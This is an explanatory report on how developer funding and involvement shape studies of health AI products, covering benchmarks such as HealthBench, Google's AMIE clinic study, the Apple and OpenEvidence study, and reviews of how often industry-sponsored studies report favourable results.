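# Company-funded studies of health AI products: conflicts of interest, disclosure and the independence of results

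## Who pays for, runs and reports a study of a health AI product

A health AI product is software that uses machine learning to help with medical care, or to answer people's questions about their health. Some products read images: the software marks a suspicious area on a scan, say, or drafts the written report on a chest X-ray. Others support clinicians while they work, by answering a doctor's typed question from the medical literature or by writing up the notes of a consultation. And there are chatbots for the general public, whose users may or may not go on to see a doctor. The developer is the company that makes or sells the product, or the model inside it. (Many products run on another company's model, so one product can have two developers.)

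Much of the published evidence on whether health AI products work comes from studies in which the developer had some part. In some, the developer only pays a university to do the study, while in others it designs the study, supplies the data, does the statistics and writes the paper. The risk to the result is quite different in each case, but a reader who knows only that a study was "industry-funded" can't tell which arrangement was used.

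### Kinds of study

The cheapest kind of study is usually a benchmark. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, describe benchmarks as fixed, shared sets of test questions with correct answers or grading rubrics. The questions are often exam items or vignettes (short written patient cases). OpenAI's HealthBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 5,000 conversations about health. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, call those conversations real-world, but Feng and colleagues count them as hypothetical because physicians and AI agents devised the questions together.

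A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee people will get good results from the tool. According to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), an Oxford study found that chatbots identified the right condition in nearly 95% of clinical cases, while everyday users reached the right answer less than 35% of the time.

A retrospective accuracy test runs the product on stored records or images for which researchers already have the right answer. External validation means testing the model on records from patients or sites that played no part in building it. Without it, a high score may only mean that the model has learned the quirks of one hospital's scanners.

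In a reader study, clinicians judge cases with and without the product's help, so researchers can see how it affects their judgment. The effect can be mixed, as reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

A randomised trial goes further by assigning patients or clinicians by chance to either the product or a comparator, such as usual care, doctors working alone or a rival product. Because the groups are formed by chance, a large enough difference between them afterwards is probably due to the product. But trials are slow and expensive. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, list the lack of clinical trials and long-term studies among the factors that keep AI out of clinical practice.

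Whatever the study's design, researchers can measure dozens of outcomes and report only the favorable ones. The standard safeguard is to name a primary outcome, the one result that will count as the study's main test, and to prespecify the outcomes and analysis, which means fixing them in writing before anyone sees the data.

### The jobs a developer can do

Under the ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* (the initials stand for the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors), a paper should explain what part its backers played in the design, the data, the analysis, the writing and the decision to submit. For a health AI product, the jobs look roughly like this:

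- Paying. The funder is whoever pays for the study, in money or in kind. In-kind support is any help other than money, such as free computing credits or technical advice.
- Supplying the product, which includes picking the version and the settings.
- Choosing the data: which patients, images or questions the product will face, and what the comparator will be.
- Recruiting the raters who judge the answers. These may be doctors or other AI models.
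- Analysing the results.
- Writing the paper. An author can get every number right and still produce spin, which is reporting that makes a result look better than the data warrant.
- Deciding whether to publish at all, and when.

The word "sponsor" has two meanings. In clinical research, the sponsor is the organisation legally responsible for starting and managing a study, which may differ from the funder. For example, a university hospital can sponsor a trial that a company pays for. But many people, including the ICMJE in its text, use the word for whoever gave the money.

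Readers who check only who paid for a study can easily miss a company that gave in-kind support. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the record of a workshop, Adrian Hernandez of Duke University described an imaginary pilot trial funded by a nonprofit, with free or heavily discounted help from a research technology company. The company wants a positive result because it plans to raise money from investors and perhaps sell shares to the public.

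### Degrees of independence

At one end of the range, every author has a tie to the developer. DR. INFO is an AI assistant that answers clinicians' questions. Its 2026 pilot study has nine authors, all of whom list the developer, Synduct GmbH of Munich, as an affiliation. Four also list hospital or university posts in Portugal. In the study, 29 physicians and medical students used the assistant for five working days and rated how far they agreed that it saved them time. The average rating was 4.27 out of 5. The study had no comparator and relied on users' own impressions of the time saved. Corga da Silva and colleagues call the findings preliminary and ask for larger controlled studies with objective measures.

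Writing up the results still involved choices. Pilot participants also rated how likely they were to recommend the product, from 0 to 10. The usual score is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below. Among the 16 people who filled in the last form, the score was 81. The abstract also gives a "conservative" figure of 44.8, which results from treating the 13 people who skipped the form as if they had answered 7 or 8. Treating them as if they had answered 6 or below would give a score of zero.

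Many studies have both company and outside authors, so it is useful to check who did what. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) evaluates an AI agent inside an electronic health record. Four of its authors are employees or contractors of Canvas Medical and developed the platform that supplied the study's data. One of the four designed the study, ran the analysis and drafted the manuscript. The clinicians among the authors wrote and checked the scoring rubrics, and Canvas paid for the rubrics' development.

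*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) also has a mix of company and outside authors, but they divided the work differently. The two senior authors hold shares in the company Soombit.ai, where one is chief technical officer and the other medical director. They led the planning and supervision, while a co-author with no tie to the company controlled the data and did all of the analysis. This protects the statistics but not the choice of what to study, which the two shareholders helped to make.

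In other studies, a company gives money or help and outsiders do the analysis. Feng and colleagues, who work at universities and teaching hospitals, compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, with three general-purpose models. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written each one. But the main set of questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company generated the surveys and emailed them to physicians, following a plan it had agreed with the researchers.

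OpenEvidence did best. The prespecified primary outcome was the "win difference", which is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. (A system that wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties the rest scores 25 points.) For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored about 25 points on its own users' questions and about 14 on questions from HealthBench. The HealthBench sample was much smaller, so chance may explain some of the gap. Another possible explanation is that the tool does better on the kind of question its developer tuned it for. Feng and colleagues say this tuning makes their overall result unsurprising. They released the questions, answers, ratings and code, so anyone can redo the statistics. The release covers 620 questions, while doctors send the platform more than a million a day.

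A study is independent in the most basic sense if the developer neither funded nor co-wrote it. Feng and colleagues' study does not meet this standard, because running the surveys was in-kind support from the developer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) does. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google through access available to any customer, and Afrasyab declares no financial or employment tie to any of the four. But Afrasyab's own company, Kinvectum AB, paid for the work, and Afrasyab was the sole author and one of the three human raters, so Afrasyab does not claim to be independent of the funder.

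Past ties to a developer also make it harder to say whether a study is independent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) has two authors who had earlier worked as contractors on OpenAI's health and safety initiatives. They state that this work was unrelated and ended before the research began. A stricter definition of "independent" could exclude studies by authors with such ties, or any study that relied on the developer for data, but fewer studies would then qualify.

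### What a conflict of interest is

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or career, will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary interest, such as valid results or the welfare of patients. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences the person. Identifying one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional", so saying that a Canvas employee has a conflict when analysing a Canvas study is not an accusation.

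Most readers can't judge a study well enough to ignore the researchers' finances, as researchers sometimes say they should. Readers see the finished paper but not the many small decisions behind it, a lot of which could reasonably have gone either way. Asking researchers about their motives doesn't help much either, because a secondary interest can influence people without their noticing.

Financial interests get most of the attention because they are easier to measure and regulate, and the National Academies explicitly say they are not necessarily more corrupting than other interests. Outside academics also have secondary interests, such as promotion and recognition. But Hernandez argued that having an interest is not enough to create a conflict, and that institutions can manage most of the conflicts that do arise.

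A developer's employees often have a financial interest beyond their salary because they hold equity, an ownership stake in the company. Equity includes ordinary shares and stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price and so gain value as the share price rises. It also includes restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that an employee receives after staying for a set time. Authors declare these holdings in a paper's competing-interest statement.

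### Why developers test their own products

Companies fund and run studies of their own health AI products mostly because they are the ones who can. Before launch, outsiders can't test a product unless the company gives them access. Even after launch, the most useful data tend to stay inside the company. Feng and colleagues note that companies seldom release the real questions doctors ask their tools. Studies are also expensive because physicians must be paid for their time, and it is hard to recruit enough of them to rate answers (a problem that OpenEvidence's mailing helped to solve). The law often requires companies to do this work too, since regulators expect whoever wants to sell a medical device to produce the evidence for it.

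None of this is improper. Companies should test their products before patients use them, and a small pilot like Synduct's is a sensible step before anyone pays for a trial. The National Academies credit ties between industry and medicine with important benefits, particularly new tests and treatments. Khan and colleagues worry that private funding may favour industry over patients, but they also accept that getting AI into clinical practice usually takes an industry partner. The developer's involvement is a reason to check which jobs it did, but it isn't a reason to reject the study.

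### The Apple and OpenEvidence study

On 15 November 2026 Apple launched the Apple Health AI Usage Study, which is open to up to 200,000 adults in the United States. Participants put health questions to a study app and get plain-language answers with links to peer-reviewed sources. They can let the app use data from their phones, such as resting heart rate or lab results. According to Quasim's *Can AI answer your health questions?* (2026), the study will run for more than a year, with monthly surveys. Apple wants to learn how good the answers are, whether people understand them, what makes people trust them, and what people then do about their health.

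OpenEvidence supplies the study's medical AI. Apple designed the research app and, according to ABC News, uses its own technology to turn the medical material into easy-to-understand answers. Participants write the questions and rate the answers, and Apple keeps the study data. Apple did not say in its announcement how the two companies split the cost, who will analyse the results, or who will decide what to publish. It also did not mention a comparator. Without one, the study can't show whether people do better with the app than without it, even with 200,000 participants.

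Apple says the study is meant to inform the design of health AI "for Apple and the industry". It has not said whether the technology will end up in its products, though Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*, points out that the findings could feed into product development. That is a good reason to run a study, since a company considering a health chatbot should find out how people misread one. But a product team can learn a great deal from what users trust and understand without establishing whether the advice is right, which is what patients mostly need to know.

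A company's ties to medical journals may also complicate publication. OpenEvidence says it develops its platform in partnership with the NEJM Group and the JAMA Network, whose journals are among the obvious places to submit a large medical study.

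## How study design can favour the company's product

A company can get a flattering result without any false data, because a team that favours its own product at each choice can reach a very different result from a neutral team. Two pieces of company research, one from OpenAI and one from Google, involved most of the choices that matter, including a few that made the company's own product look worse.

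OpenAI released its HealthBench benchmark in 2025. In April 2026 it added HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on how clinicians use chatbots to get advice on a patient's care, write documents and look up research. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues report in *HealthBench Professional* (2026) that OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians, running the model GPT-5.4, beat all the other models and the physicians. It scored 59.0 and the physicians 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

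Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it on patients who had booked urgent care appointments at one Boston clinic. A physician watched each chat live, and the doctor due to see the patient received the transcript before the visit. The analysis covers 98 patients, with no comparison group. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

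### Test cases and patients

A neutral team would test the product on a random sample of questions or patients from ordinary use. OpenAI didn't use such a sample for HealthBench. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some conversations were synthetic, others came from people trying to make the models fail, and OpenAI selected conversations for difficulty.

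A model's score depends heavily on how difficult the test conversations are. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4o scored 32.0 on the full HealthBench set and 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of especially difficult conversations. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2 on the full set and 46.2 on the subset. A HealthBench score is therefore not the share of everyday health questions that a model gets right.

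For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI started with 15,079 candidate examples and made those that were difficult for its own recent models about 3.5 times as common. If 10% of the candidates were difficult, for example, about 35% of the test cases would be. In about a third of the cases, physicians were trying to make the model fail. Hicks and colleagues say that a hard test can keep measuring progress as models improve. This is a reasonable justification, since a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them.

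The team looked for cases where OpenAI's models failed, but not for cases where rival models or physicians failed, which probably put OpenAI at a disadvantage. But the cases may favour OpenAI in a less visible way. They are conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, so they cover work people already think of giving to a chatbot and leave out the parts of medicine that need a physical examination.

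Readers of a clinic study can check how many patients dropped out at each stage. The Boston clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the AMIE study. Of the eligible patients, 140 agreed by phone to join, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 went on to their appointment. The team excluded pregnant patients because of the hospital ethics board's rules, and people with mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervising physician could watch. This was a sensible safety measure, but it probably made the sample younger. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, while only 39% of the participants were 50 or older.

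### The comparator

A fair comparator is whatever patients or doctors would otherwise use, under its normal conditions. Companies sometimes compare a new product with their own older one instead. Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, describes a Google health agent that beat Google's general-purpose Gemini at personal health tasks, though 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. The comparison shows whether Google's extra engineering helped, but not whether a patient would do better with the agent than with a rival's product or a call to a nurse.

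A comparator can also be the right one but work under a handicap. In earlier AMIE studies, doctors interviewed patient actors by text chat only, and AMIE did better than they did. Brodeur and colleagues concede that doctors don't normally work this way. In the Boston study the doctors saw patients in person or by video as usual, and AMIE's lead disappeared. Raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, and they preferred the doctors' plans for practicality and cost. (The model and the patients had changed too, so the handicap may not explain the whole difference.)

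OpenAI compared ChatGPT for Clinicians with physicians who were specialists in the relevant field and had web access and unlimited time. But the physicians had to write chat replies, which a program marked against a checklist, and a good doctor isn't necessarily good at that. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 15 points higher than the physicians. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* (2026), lists the underlying model, GPT-5.4, at 48.1 on its own, so about 11 of those points come from what OpenAI built around it. A finished clinical product is more naturally compared with other finished clinical products than with models on their own.

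The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the visits went better than they would have without AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) say so in a blog post for Google, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, and describe the study as a first step from simulations to real patients, to be followed by larger, controlled studies. It makes sense to check that a chatbot is safe under supervision before setting up a randomised trial like the one that tested AI Consult, a tool for clinicians in Kenya. The problem comes when someone uses that safety check as evidence that the chatbot improves care.

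### Raters and the answer key

Ideally, the raters have no stake in the product and don't know which model produced each answer, as when physicians compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of other models. The people who write the answer key should have no stake in the product either.

HealthBench scores answers using rubrics. For each conversation, physicians listed what a good answer should include and avoid, and assigned points to each item. HealthBench has 48,562 such criteria, about ten per conversation. OpenAI worked on it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. For HealthBench Professional, at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric, in three rounds.

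Grading one model on HealthBench takes tens of thousands of small judgments, so OpenAI uses another model as the grader. *When Rubrics Fail* (Pan et al., 2026) lists the recommended graders as GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional. OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against doctors' judgments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But GPT-5.4 is also the model inside the top-scoring product, so it graded its own answers and may have favoured answers in its own style. Repeating the grading with other companies' models would test for this. Pan et al. did so for HealthBench, using three graders from different model families, and knew of no earlier systematic study of how much the choice of grader matters.

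A rubric can also miss errors that nobody thought to list. If no criterion mentions the dose, an answer with a dangerous dose may lose no points. Pan et al. tested for this by inserting errors into answers and marking both the original and altered versions. If both versions got the same result on every criterion, the marking had missed the error. They conclude that rubrics can miss made-up facts.

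The physicians who help OpenAI measure its models also help improve them. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and also uses it to shape how ChatGPT answers. This works well for product development, but it means that OpenAI trains and tests its models on the same group's idea of a good answer. Doctors outside the network might want something different, such as a shorter answer.

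All eight physicians who rated the chats and treatment plans in the AMIE study were co-authors. Some had been safety supervisors, although none rated a chat they had supervised. Three other co-authors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record without seeing AMIE's output, and two of the three then judged whether AMIE had found it. One of those two, Adam Rodman, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. Readers can often find such overlap by matching the raters' initials to the author list.

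The answer key was partly circular. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgment. In many of those cases the clinician could have read AMIE's suggestions first, and any influence they had would make AMIE look more accurate. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is less robust in such cases, but not because of this possible influence. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these 52 cases, but not significantly.

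Blinding (hiding from raters which answer came from which source) is also worth checking. Brodeur and colleagues cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length, because AMIE's lists were usually longer and would have revealed their source. They then asked raters to guess the source. Raters guessed in 84% of cases and were right in "only 59%". The 59% seems to be a share of all 98 cases, including those where raters made no guess. If so, about 70% of the guesses were right, and the blinding was weaker than it first appears.

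### Outcomes

Researchers usually call a result positive, or "statistically significant", if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose a product has no effect at all. A team that tests one outcome has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. With k independent outcomes, the chance of finding nothing on every one is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

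1 − 0.95^k

If a study tests a useless product on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). With twenty outcomes, it is 64%. Some of these flukes will go against the product, but a company that controls the paper can leave them out. If flukes are equally likely in both directions, the chance of at least one in the product's favour is 22% for ten outcomes (1 − 0.975^10). Real outcomes tend to overlap, because satisfied patients are usually trusting too, and this generally makes the chance somewhat smaller.

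Prespecifying a single primary outcome limits the study's main claim to one test, which avoids the extra false positives that come from testing many outcomes. A surprising result on another outcome is then a lead for the next study. When several outcomes matter, the team can correct for multiple tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each would have to pass at 0.5%, and the chance of any false positive would fall to 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%. However, the stricter threshold means the study will miss more real effects.

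Neither safeguard helps much unless someone compares the paper with the plan. Google's team publicly registered the AMIE study. A copy of the registration on the website Syfrah gives a time frame of up to four weeks for diagnostic accuracy, but the paper used records from eight weeks after the visit. The longer period probably gives a more reliable final diagnosis, so the difference looks harmless. In another study, the same comparison might show that the planned primary outcome was missing from the paper.

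The AMIE study had multiple primary outcomes: safety stops, the quality of the conversations as measured by several questionnaires, and surveys of patients and doctors. This is reasonable for a feasibility study, because the team wanted to learn many things at once. But it makes it hard to say what result would have counted as failure.

An outcome can also be too crude to capture all of a product's errors. The best-known AMIE result is that the supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. If an event never occurs in 100 chats, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, since at that rate about 5% of 100-chat samples would contain no such event. A chat could also contain an error without being stopped, because supervisors had instructions to correct mistakes with the patient afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues list three occasions when a supervisor stepped in with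 a remark. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version later published in *The Lancet*, reports up to six chats that supervisors corrected or added to. A hospital would learn more from a count of all errors, graded by severity, than from a count of stops.

### Changing the product during the study

A study's results apply to the version of the product it tested, so a neutral team stops changing the product before the first test case. Halfway through the AMIE study, after 50 chats, the system became too slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The switch was needed to avoid leaving patients waiting for replies, and Brodeur and colleagues expected it to make the results only slightly worse. But the overall figures combine results from two systems, and a hospital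 considering either one would need separate results for each.

A developer can tune a product to a benchmark without copying the answers, by repeatedly trying changes and keeping whatever raises the score. Wizwand's leaderboard shows four versions of one medical system, MDIA, with scores of 52.2, 58.5, 61.7 and 62.7 on HealthBench Professional. All four have entries from May 2026, the month after the benchmark came out. Some or all of the gain may be real medical improvement, but the public test can't show how much. To measure that, the developer would need to test the final version once on unseen questions, and rising scores across versions on the same questions are a good reason to ask for such a test.

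### Analysis

After collecting the data, the study team still has to choose how to score answers, handle missing ones and analyse the results. HealthBench Professional, for example, reduces the scores of long answers. This is sound, because a model could otherwise collect points by mentioning everything, but the size of the penalty affects which model wins. In *InclusionMed*, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the benchmark. Before the length penalty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 84% of the completeness criteria, weighted by points, against about 74% for OpenAI's two leading models, and was slightly ahead on accuracy. With the penalty, an OpenAI model had the best score in nine of the 14 body-system categories. If a developer reports scores with and without the penalty, readers can see how much it affects the results.

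Missing survey answers can also favour a product. In the AMIE study, doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. In 33 of the remaining 44, they said it had helped them prepare. That is 75% of the surveys from doctors who had read it, but about a third of all visits. The first figure is better for judging the transcript or summary, and the second for judging whether the whole arrangement worked in a busy clinic.

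Correcting for multiple tests can favour the product when the company hopes to find no difference, because the correction makes it harder for any difference to count as significant. Brodeur and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction when they compared AMIE with the doctors on five ratings. For how appropriate the treatment plans were, they report a p-value of 0.1 (the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference). If that value already includes the correction, as the value of 1.0 for safety suggests, the uncorrected value was about 0.02, which would normally count as significant.

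Failing to find a difference among 98 patients doesn't show that two things are equally good. To show that, the team would have to state in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then show that the real difference is smaller.

### What the company releases

A company can publish only its good results. It can also publish a score without the material others need to check it, which is common among medical benchmarks. Nie and colleagues examined 388 of these benchmarks and found that only 104 came with enough material for someone else to reproduce the test directly, while 93 had no public material.

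According to The Decoder, OpenAI put all of HealthBench's test data and evaluation methods online. HealthBench Professional is also open. Outsiders can therefore read and dispute the rubrics, score the answers with a different grader, or test a rival's model. Pan et al. and Nie et al. both relied on this openness. Outsiders could also fairly easily expose a false score for a publicly available model.

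But rerunning a test repeats most of its designer's choices. Nie and colleagues kept OpenAI's cases, its scoring rules and GPT-5.4 as the grader, so any bias in these would carry over into their results. They also ran the same models on PhysicianBench, which tests how well AI agents work in an electronic health record. There, the two OpenAI models that had led in most categories of HealthBench Professional came seventh and ninth among the ten models that ranked highest overall. This doesn't prove that HealthBench Professional favours OpenAI's models, because the two benchmarks measure different skills, but it shows how much a company's ranking can depend on which test people use. Openness about one test doesn't remove that problem. It also makes tuning easier, since every developer can now adjust its models to the published questions.

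Brodeur and colleagues did not release the code or prompts for AMIE, Google's medical AI, partly because both rely on Google's internal systems and partly because of the risks of unsupervised use. So outsiders can study the published results but can't run the same system on new patients.

### Wording

Spin can be as simple as picking the most flattering of several true numbers. The abstract of the AMIE study reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. AMIE's first choice was right in 56% of cases. That figure is in the body of the paper and in Google's blog post, so it wasn't hidden, but people who read only the abstract won't see it.

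The same blog post says that patients' trust in AI increased after they used AMIE, but that result comes from a questionnaire about attitudes to AI in general. On questions about AMIE itself, fewer than half of the patients felt that it seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. Brodeur and colleagues also describe the participants as "all-comers" because the study included both video and in-person visits, although it excluded several groups of patients.

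Claims tend to be stronger in the publicity than in the paper. In October 2026 Google announced the *Lancet* publication with a post by Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The evidence on relationships in the March version of the paper comes mainly from interviews with 20 patients and ten doctors, and the study had no comparison group without AMIE. The words "suggests" and "could" keep the headline from being false, but most readers will remember the claim without them.

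A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the rate of health responses flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it didn't give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. OpenAI's own automated monitors flagged the responses, so the figure also depends on how many errors they can detect.

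## How often developers are involved, and whether their studies report better results

In the specialties where researchers have counted, companies took part in roughly half of health AI studies or more, so the design choices described above could affect the evidence as a whole. It is harder to say whether the studies involving companies report better results, because very few people have checked.

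### Counting independent studies

Reviewers who count independent studies usually list the products on sale in one specialty, collect the published studies of each, and check whether the company is among the authors or funders.

In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) reviewed software that analyses images of the eye, mostly to detect damage from diabetes. They found 36 products approved in Europe, Australia or the United States, and 131 studies of them. Fifty of the studies (38%) were independent of the manufacturer, though the abstract gives 49 (37%). Seven products had no published studies, eight had one, and the most studied had 22.

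The manufacturer directly funded 14 of the other 81 studies, and people affiliated with it co-wrote 80. Ong and colleagues label all 81 as having both ties, but since only 14 were funded, the 81 must have had at least one tie, and only 13 had both. The other 67 studies with a company co-author had no direct company funding. Checking only the funding statements would therefore miss more than four-fifths of the studies in which a manufacturer took part.

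Independent studies are rarer still in digital pathology, where software reads images of tissue slides. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) looked at 26 products on the European and British markets. Eleven had no publications. The other 15 had 23 publications, including five preprints, and only four of the 23 (17%) were independent in the basic sense of having no company authors or funding. The 17% is a rough figure, because one more independent study would raise it by about three percentage points.

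Radiology has much more evidence, and two reviews by overlapping teams show how the share of independent papers changed. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, checked the author lists, funding sources and disclosures of 237 papers on 100 products on the European market. They judged 116 of the papers (49%) independent by the same standard. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the review for the 173 products on the market in March 2023 and judged 188 of 421 further papers (45%) independent. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

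Over the same period, the share of radiology products with no peer-reviewed evidence fell from 64% to 34%. Among the 85 products in both reviews, it fell from 61% to 19%, so products seem much more likely to have evidence after more time on the market. Although the evidence grew quickly, companies still took part in about half of the studies.

Readers sometimes cannot tell whether a study is independent. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* covers 43 studies that tested software on outside data, and 12 of them named neither the software nor its developer. Of the other 31, 16 declared a conflict of interest involving the product or its developer, and nine received funding from the developer.

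Counts of funding and authorship also leave out other ties. According to AuntMinnie's *AI industry paid $39.7M for radiology devices between 2017 and 2023*, makers of AI medical devices paid health professionals and hospitals $179 million from 2017 to 2023. A doctor who received some of that money could write a study that counts as independent under the definitions above.

In *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) looked for manufacturer ties in 48 randomised trials of software that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy. They counted funding, co-authorship, joint development, lecture fees and free or borrowed equipment as ties. They found ties in 29 trials and none in the other 19 (40%). That is about the same independent share as in eye care, even though the eye-care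 definition of a tie was much narrower.

### What the research on drugs and devices found

For about 25 years, researchers have studied how industry funding affects medical research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, which is to gather the trials in one area of medicine, group them by funder, and compare the outcomes.

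The standard reference is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues (2017), which was still the version on Cochrane's website in August 2026. It combines 75 papers of this kind, which together compare more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to have favourable results (a risk ratio of 1.27). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

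The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, ran from 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio was 1.24 in an earlier version, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*. It hardly changed when the number of pooled papers rose from 14 to 25.

The ratio for favourable conclusions, as opposed to favourable results, was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on results as moderate. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to support any conclusion.

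Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients or kept track of them, and the company-sponsored studies had better blinding. They conclude that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checklists don't detect. This is plausible, since those checklists mostly assess whether a trial was run properly. A trial can pass every item and still use a weak comparator or test a question whose answer was already clear.

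Not all studies find a link between industry sponsorship and positive results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, lists 11 earlier studies in surgery. Five found a link. The other six, which included the only two that had searched for trials systematically, did not. However, a single specialty may have too few trials to reveal a modest link.

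Newer figures cover 600 of the most-cited clinical trials published after 2018. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that 68% had industry funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those funded by industry and others together.

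The paper reports this gap as an odds ratio of 2.9, but the industry-only trials had favourable results only about 1.15 times as often as the others (the risk ratio, 92% divided by 80%). Many readers will misread the odds ratio as "nearly three times as often". Odds are favourable results divided by unfavourable ones, here 279 to 24 for the industry-only trials and 85 to 21 for the others.

Researchers' personal finances show a similar pattern. Lead investigators had financial ties to drug companies in 76% of positive drug trials and 49% of negative ones, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

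It isn't clear how far these findings apply to AI. Lundh and colleagues stopped searching in 2015, before most of today's health AI products existed, and only four of the papers they reviewed let them check whether devices differ from drugs. Software is also much cheaper to test than drugs. A company can run a new version on stored scans in an afternoon and tell nobody if it does badly, which is hardly possible with a drug trial. But outsiders can often repeat a software test themselves, which they can rarely afford to do with a drug trial.

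### The few tests in AI research

There seems to be no review of AI studies on the scale of the Cochrane review. The closest comparison is a small part of *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024). This review pooled 17 studies of commercial software for detecting broken bones on X-rays, and compared the industry-funded studies with the rest.

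When the software worked alone, its sensitivity (the share of real fractures it flagged) was 0.94 in four industry-funded studies and 0.89 in 11 others. Its specificity (the share of unbroken bones it did not flag) was 0.86 in the funded studies and 0.90 in the others. Husarek and colleagues ran no statistical test on these differences, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Suppose the software reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show a fracture. At the funded studies' rates, it would miss 12 fractures and raise 112 false alarms. At the other studies' rates, it would miss 22 and raise 80. The difference looks more like a lower threshold for raising an alarm than a better product. A company could still advertise the 0.94 sensitivity and leave out the false alarms, and Husarek and colleagues raise a similar concern.

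Differences in how the studies confirmed fractures may also explain part of the gap. Two studies checked the software against CT scans, which show fractures that X-rays can miss. They reported the lowest sensitivities, 0.42 and 0.72, and neither had industry funding. Husarek and colleagues also divided the studies by funding alone, so they would have put a study with company co-authors but no company money in the group without industry funding. In eye care, most of the studies with company involvement were of that kind.

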